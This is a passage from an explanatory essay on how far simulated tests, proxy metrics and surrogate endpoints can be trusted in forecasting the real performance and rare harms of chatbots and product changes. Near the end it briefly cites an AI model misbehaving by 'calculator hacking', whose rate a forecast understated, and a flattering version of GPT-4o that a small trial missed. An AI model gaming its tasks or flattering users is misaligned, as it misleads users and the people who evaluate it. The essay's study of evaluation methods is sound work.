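The correction is valid only if the real cases are a random sample of the conditions the team cares about. Suppose the simulator overstates the chatbot's success by 4 points on simple requests and by 20 on complex ones, and requests are split evenly between the two. The team should subtract 12 points. If a cautious company sends the new chatbot only simple requests, it will subtract only 4, and its estimate will be 8 points too high, an error that the confidence interval doesn't account for.

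The robot-testing procedure in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) avoids the problem by drawing all the test environments first and then randomly choosing which ones to try in reality. Badithela and colleagues couldn't do this for objects because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Their additional simulated objects came from a different catalogue. With four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones, so the correction lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. This makes the estimate more accurate if the additional objects represent those the robot will encounter, but less accurate if the 120 real objects do.

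The team must also simulate the paired cases exactly as it simulates the others. If it builds profiles of the 200 customers from their conversations with the new chatbot, the profiles will leak information about the real outcomes, and the measured gap will be too small to correct the other 10,000 cases. Tuning the simulator on the 200 conversations causes the same problem. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that such reuse makes confidence intervals too narrow.

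Sometimes a team has plenty of simulated results but can't match them to individual real cases. *X4Val* (2026) describes a robotics method that trains a model on a limited number of real outcomes and abundant data from elsewhere, then uses the model's predictions to reduce the noise in the real results.

All of these methods for estimating a new system's performance require some real use of it. Two hundred customers had to use a chatbot that might have been worse than the old one. Paid volunteers could take their place, but the corrected estimate would then describe volunteers rather than customers. The approach also works poorly for very rare harms, which 200 conversations would probably miss.

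### Using a correction for the next system

A correction estimated on one chatbot may be wrong for another. Suppose the company develops a second chatbot, which resolves 75% of requests in simulation. Subtracting the first chatbot's 10-point correction gives 65%, but this assumes that the simulator overstates both chatbots' resolution rates by the same amount.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* sets out conditions under which a team can recover the true effect of a change by calibrating simulated outcomes against human ones. One is surrogacy, which means roughly that people with the same simulated outcome have the same expected real outcome, whichever version they saw. Another is comparability, which means the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the calibration data as in the new test. A simulator violates surrogacy if, for example, a discount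 banner raises simulated clicks more than real ones.

Calibration on pre-test data uses only behaviour under the old version, so it relies on assumptions about how people will respond to the new one. Hut and Masoero describe this method as similar in spirit to prediction-powered inference. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* concludes that an A/B test on simulated people is "correct only by assumption", while one on real people is correct by design. The assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

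A team can measure how much the simulator's bias varies between systems by comparing simulated and real results for several of them. Suppose it has tested five chatbots on 200 real requests each, and the simulator overstated their success rates by 10, 4, 12, −1 and 9 percentage points. The average is 6.8 points, so if a sixth chatbot scores 75% in simulation, the best forecast of its real success rate is about 68%. But the 1,000 real requests give only five observations of the bias. If biases are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the sixth chatbot is about 52% to 84%. Testing that chatbot itself on 200 real requests would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 6 points.

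## How the decision sets the amount of evidence

If a company expects a new chatbot to resolve between 52% and 84% of requests, it knows enough to try the chatbot on 200 customers, but not enough to replace one that already resolves 65%, because the new one could do worse. The number of past comparisons a team needs therefore depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would cause and whether a live test would catch the mistake.

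### Filtering candidates and skipping the live test

Suppose a shop has 100 new page designs. Twenty are good, and each would add $50,000 in profit. The other 80 are bad, and each would lose $50,000. A live test costs $5,000, including sales lost while it runs, and we assume for simplicity that it always gives the right answer. The shop's simulator approves 80% of the good designs and 30% of the bad ones, so it approves 16 good designs and 24 bad ones.

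| Policy | Good designs released | Bad designs released | Live tests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 | $500,000 |
| Test 40 at random | 8 | 0 | 40 | $200,000 |
| Test the 40 approved | 16 | 0 | 40 | $600,000 |
| Release the 40 approved untested | 16 | 24 | 0 | −$400,000 |

If the shop can run only 40 tests, it risks little by using a simulator with a short track record. A simulator with no skill would do as well as a random choice, so the shop loses only if the simulator is worse than chance.

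If the shop could test all 100 designs, it would need better evidence before filtering. The important errors would then be false negatives, as at Criteo. Filtering with a simulator that approved 60% of the good designs instead of 80% would bring in $420,000, less than testing everything. If the simulator approves 30% of bad designs, filtering pays only if it also approves at least 69% of good ones. A record of 16 approvals from 20 good designs isn't enough to show that, because its 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%.

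Skipping the live test makes sense only if the chance that an approved design is bad, multiplied by the loss a bad design would cause, is less than the cost of the test. In this example the chance must be below 10%, but it is 60%. To be 95% confident that it was below 10%, the shop would need to see 29 approved designs in a row succeed in live tests, or 45 out of 46. Filtering produces this record as a by-product, because every approved design gets a live test.

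The answer changes if mistakes are cheap. If the shop could spot and withdraw each bad design after losing only $6,000, releasing all 40 designs untested would bring in $656,000, slightly more than testing them first.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made a similar calculation about shortening live tests at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of 200 past tests to predict each change's effect over 63 days. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on these predictions, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days. These launches included 65% of all the changes with such a gain. Netflix would therefore need about 1.54 times as many tests (1/0.65) to find the same number of winners, but two-week tests could make room for up to four times as many. The mistaken launches would have had fairly minor consequences, since no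 launch would have been significantly harmful at two months.

The study's headline figure, 95% agreement between the short and long results, is less informative. About 79% of the long results were inconclusive, so always predicting "inconclusive" would have been right about 79% of the time. The first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average, which makes agreement more likely. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. If 86.5% of the predictions and 79% of the long results were inconclusive, as Zhang and colleagues report, the two disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, so agreement was at most 92.5%.

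### The surrogate threshold effect

A team that wants to skip some live tests needs to know how large a simulated effect must be before it can count on a real one. Medical researchers face the same question when a trial measures a substitute endpoint, such as tumour growth, instead of survival. Substitutes can mislead badly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats but sharply increased deaths. *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) considers substitutes more acceptable in early research than in the large trials that decide whether a treatment works. This is much like the difference between using simulation to filter designs and using it to release them without live tests.

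Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed measuring a substitute by the smallest effect on it that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. To apply this to a simulator, a team fits a line to its $N$ past tests, predicting live effects from simulated ones. Let $a$ be the line's intercept, $b$ its slope and $s$ the residual spread, which is the typical distance between a live result and the line. For a new simulated effect $x$, the 95% prediction interval for the live effect is

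$$a + bx \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, which is larger for small samples. The last term under the root, the leverage term, adds uncertainty when $x$ is far from the simulated effects in past tests. If the team ignores that term and the intercept is zero, the interval excludes zero once $x$ exceeds

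$$x^* = \frac{t\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/N}}{b}$$

With a slope of 0.6 and a residual spread of 0.5 percentage points, the thresholds are as follows:

| Past tests | $t$ | Smallest sufficient simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 2.10 | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 2.01 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 1.97 | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1.6 points |

Beyond a few dozen tests, the threshold depends almost entirely on the simulator's error. A team with 20 tests could lower its threshold from 1.8 to 0.9 points by halving the residual spread, while collecting 180 more tests would lower it only to 1.6. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) explain in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* that an imperfect substitute leaves some prediction error however precisely a trial measures it. By contrast, a large enough trial can make the error in a direct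 measurement as small as researchers like.

Ignoring the leverage term makes small archives look better than they are. If the simulated effects in past tests had a standard deviation of 1 point, the full formula would raise the threshold after 20 tests to about 2.0 points. After five tests there would be no threshold, because the data would be compatible with a slope of zero. Molenberghs and colleagues warn that a regression on five trials can give unreliable or overly optimistic results.

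Part of the residual spread may come from noise in the past live tests. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the simulator's own error is $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$ points, and with many tests the threshold for predicting a true effect falls to about 1.3 points. In the talk *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski recommends correcting for such noise. In ten trials of treatments for colorectal cancer, the correction raised the correlation between effects on tumour progression and on survival from 0.96 to 0.99.

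The threshold also depends on the size of the new trial. In *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, a treatment would need to cut the rate of relapse or death by 54% in a fairly small trial, but by only 34% in a large one, to predict a significant gain in survival.

According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, German health assessors accept a substitute if the lower confidence limit of its correlation with the true outcome is above 0.85, and draw no conclusion from it if the upper limit is below 0.7. Otherwise, they use the threshold effect. If the example's simulated effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, their correlation with live effects would be about 0.77. The simulator would then meet neither condition after 20 tests, or even after 200.

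Not every decision needs a 95% interval. If the shop accepts a 10% chance that a design it releases is bad, the threshold after 20 tests falls from 1.8 points to about 1.1. That is still far above the 0.08 points gained by the shop's best new version. A simulator with this much error could justify skipping tests only for changes with much larger effects.

### Proxy metrics from past experiments

Some technology companies use archives of hundreds of live tests to choose proxy metrics. A proxy metric is a quick or precise measure, such as clicks, that stands in for a slow or noisy one, such as whether customers are still subscribed months later. Unlike a simulation, a proxy requires live users, but a company must likewise decide how far to trust it.

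Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of an industrial recommender. They measure a proxy's quality by the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect. As with noisy live tests, this is the correlation between the true effects multiplied by the square root of the proxy's reliability. Reliability rises with the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the new test, as in this invented example:

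| Proxy | Correlation of true effects | Reliability, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test because they are less noisy, but return visits are better in the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics, with weights that changed with the size of the test. On tests not used for fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the combination would get the direction of the effect right about 60% of the time, and the single metric about 58%. This small improvement can be worthwhile over hundreds of decisions, but it wouldn't justify relying on the proxy for a single important one.

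A company that can measure both the proxy and the main outcome can combine them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calculated the best mix of clicks and plays for a group of Netflix tests, using 15 past tests with 50 new versions. Plays matter more to Netflix, but clicks are about six times more sensitive. In the best mix, clicks get all the weight in tests with fewer than about 2 million people per version, 52% with 5 million, and about 10% with 25 million.

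Chou also simulated a rule that launches any change with a significant gain in the proxy. Larger tests made this rule more likely to launch changes with no effect on the main outcome. If the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, the false positive rate works out to about 28% with 1,000 people per version and 45% with 20,000. The larger test detects smaller proxy effects, including many that don't carry over to the main outcome. Simulators have the same weakness, because with enough simulated shoppers nearly every error becomes statistically significant. A team that released every change with a significant predicted gain could approve about half of the changes that do nothing. The surrogate threshold effect prevents this by comparing each new prediction with the size of past errors.

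Netflix has also changed its launch rule on evidence that was not significant at the usual 5% level. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the company would have gained by applying different rules to 123 past tests. To avoid the winner's curse, they used one part of each test's data to choose a version and another to measure its gain. A rule based partly on a new proxy would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09. Netflix adopted the rule because the potential gain was large and the change cost little. Accepting weaker evidence is sensible when a mistaken choice of rule does little harm and is easy to reverse. However, the 33% estimate may be too high if the same tests helped to shape the new proxy.

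Even a large archive of past experiments can lack the ones needed to build or check a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that no company can validate a proxy without long experiments, but that even a few are valuable. Building a proxy from experiments requires at least one long experiment for each metric it combines, and many companies have too few relevant ones. Teams also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are harmful, so the archives contain little evidence about how well a proxy predicts serious damage.

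Some companies use fewer past tests so that the ones they use are more relevant. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. For each new experiment, their method finds the past ones with the most similar early effects and fits a line only to those. They report better predictions than with competing methods. Using fewer past tests makes the fitted line noisier, so the method helps only if the chosen tests are similar enough to make up for the added noise.

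Shared noise can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have more clicks and more later purchases, even if the new version has no effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that randomly reshuffling users between the two versions, which removes any real effect, still produces strong correlations between metrics. Measuring the proxy on one half of the users and the outcome on the other half removes the problem. Simulators have this problem only if live results have leaked into them.

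Failing to find a fault in a proxy is weak evidence that it has none. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested a method that estimates a treatment's effect on the main outcome from early signals. In data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the method's estimates were off by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A statistical check for this fault detected it in only 11% of trials, though the check did detect a similar fault in an experiment with 14 million users. Chen recommends using the check to warn of faults but not to certify the method, and using a form of prediction-powered inference for the main analysis when a random sample of real outcomes is available.

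### Rare, serious harms

One error can outweigh many successes if a release could do great damage. Suppose releasing a new system would earn a company $1 million, but the system might have a hidden fault that would cause $100 million of damage. The release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a fault is below about 1%.

The rule of three shows how much evidence this takes. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent cases, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is below 5% when $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, so after $n$ cases without the event, any rate up to about $3/n$ is still plausible. The company would need about 300 harmless releases of comparable systems to lower that limit to 1%, which would take 25 years at one release a month. After 20 harmless releases, a risk of 14% per release would still be plausible.

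Conversations accumulate much faster than releases, but they measure something different, which is how often one version of a chatbot causes harm. After 30,000 harmless conversations, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or up to 100,000 incidents a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. After 30 million, the limit is 1 in 10 million, or 100 incidents a day. These limits apply only to that version of the chatbot, used in the same way, and they assume that the company notices every incident. If it notices only half, each limit doubles.

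Simulating the 30 million conversations would avoid exposing anyone to the harm, but the limit would then apply to the simulated rate. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. If a simulation could understate the rate of a rare harm by the same factor, the limit on the real rate would be about 1 in 480,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Simulating more conversations wouldn't fix this, because the company can measure the factor for common misbehaviour but not for a harm that has never happened.

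### Systems without a precedent

One could object that no record of past systems can validate a simulator for a system unlike any of them. The statistical methods support this objection because Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that each new test comes from the same population as the old ones. Burzykowski calls it a "leap of faith" to apply a validated substitute to a drug that works in a new way, and asks for biological arguments as well as statistical ones.

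The usual reply is that a company can release the system gradually, starting with a few users and expanding only if the outcomes match the forecasts. The company then collects evidence about the system itself, so it no longer has to rely on the system's resemblance to older ones.

The rule of three shows how fast such a release can safely grow. After $n$ harmless uses, the rate of harm could still be $3/n$, so the company should be prepared for about three incidents if the next stage has another $n$ uses, and about 30 if it has $10n$. These figures don't depend on $n$, so a company that expands tenfold at each stage accepts the same risk of about 30 incidents each time. It can keep the actual number lower by stopping at the first incident, if it finds out quickly.

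Some harms take too long to appear in a short trial. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active after one month but less active after two years. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, though changes to content quality were one of the exceptions. A small trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Other harms might appear only at scale, for example if criminals don't bother to look for a fault until millions of people use the system.

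Gradual release also provides little more evidence than one deployed comparison about whether the simulator will be right about the next system, because all the stages involve the same new version.

The objection is therefore right about the first stage, when the new system has no live record. But gradual release works well for harms that are visible, quick to appear and tolerable in small numbers. For a harm that would be unacceptable even once, the company needs another reason to think the first stage is safe, such as having withheld the tools or access the system would need to cause it.
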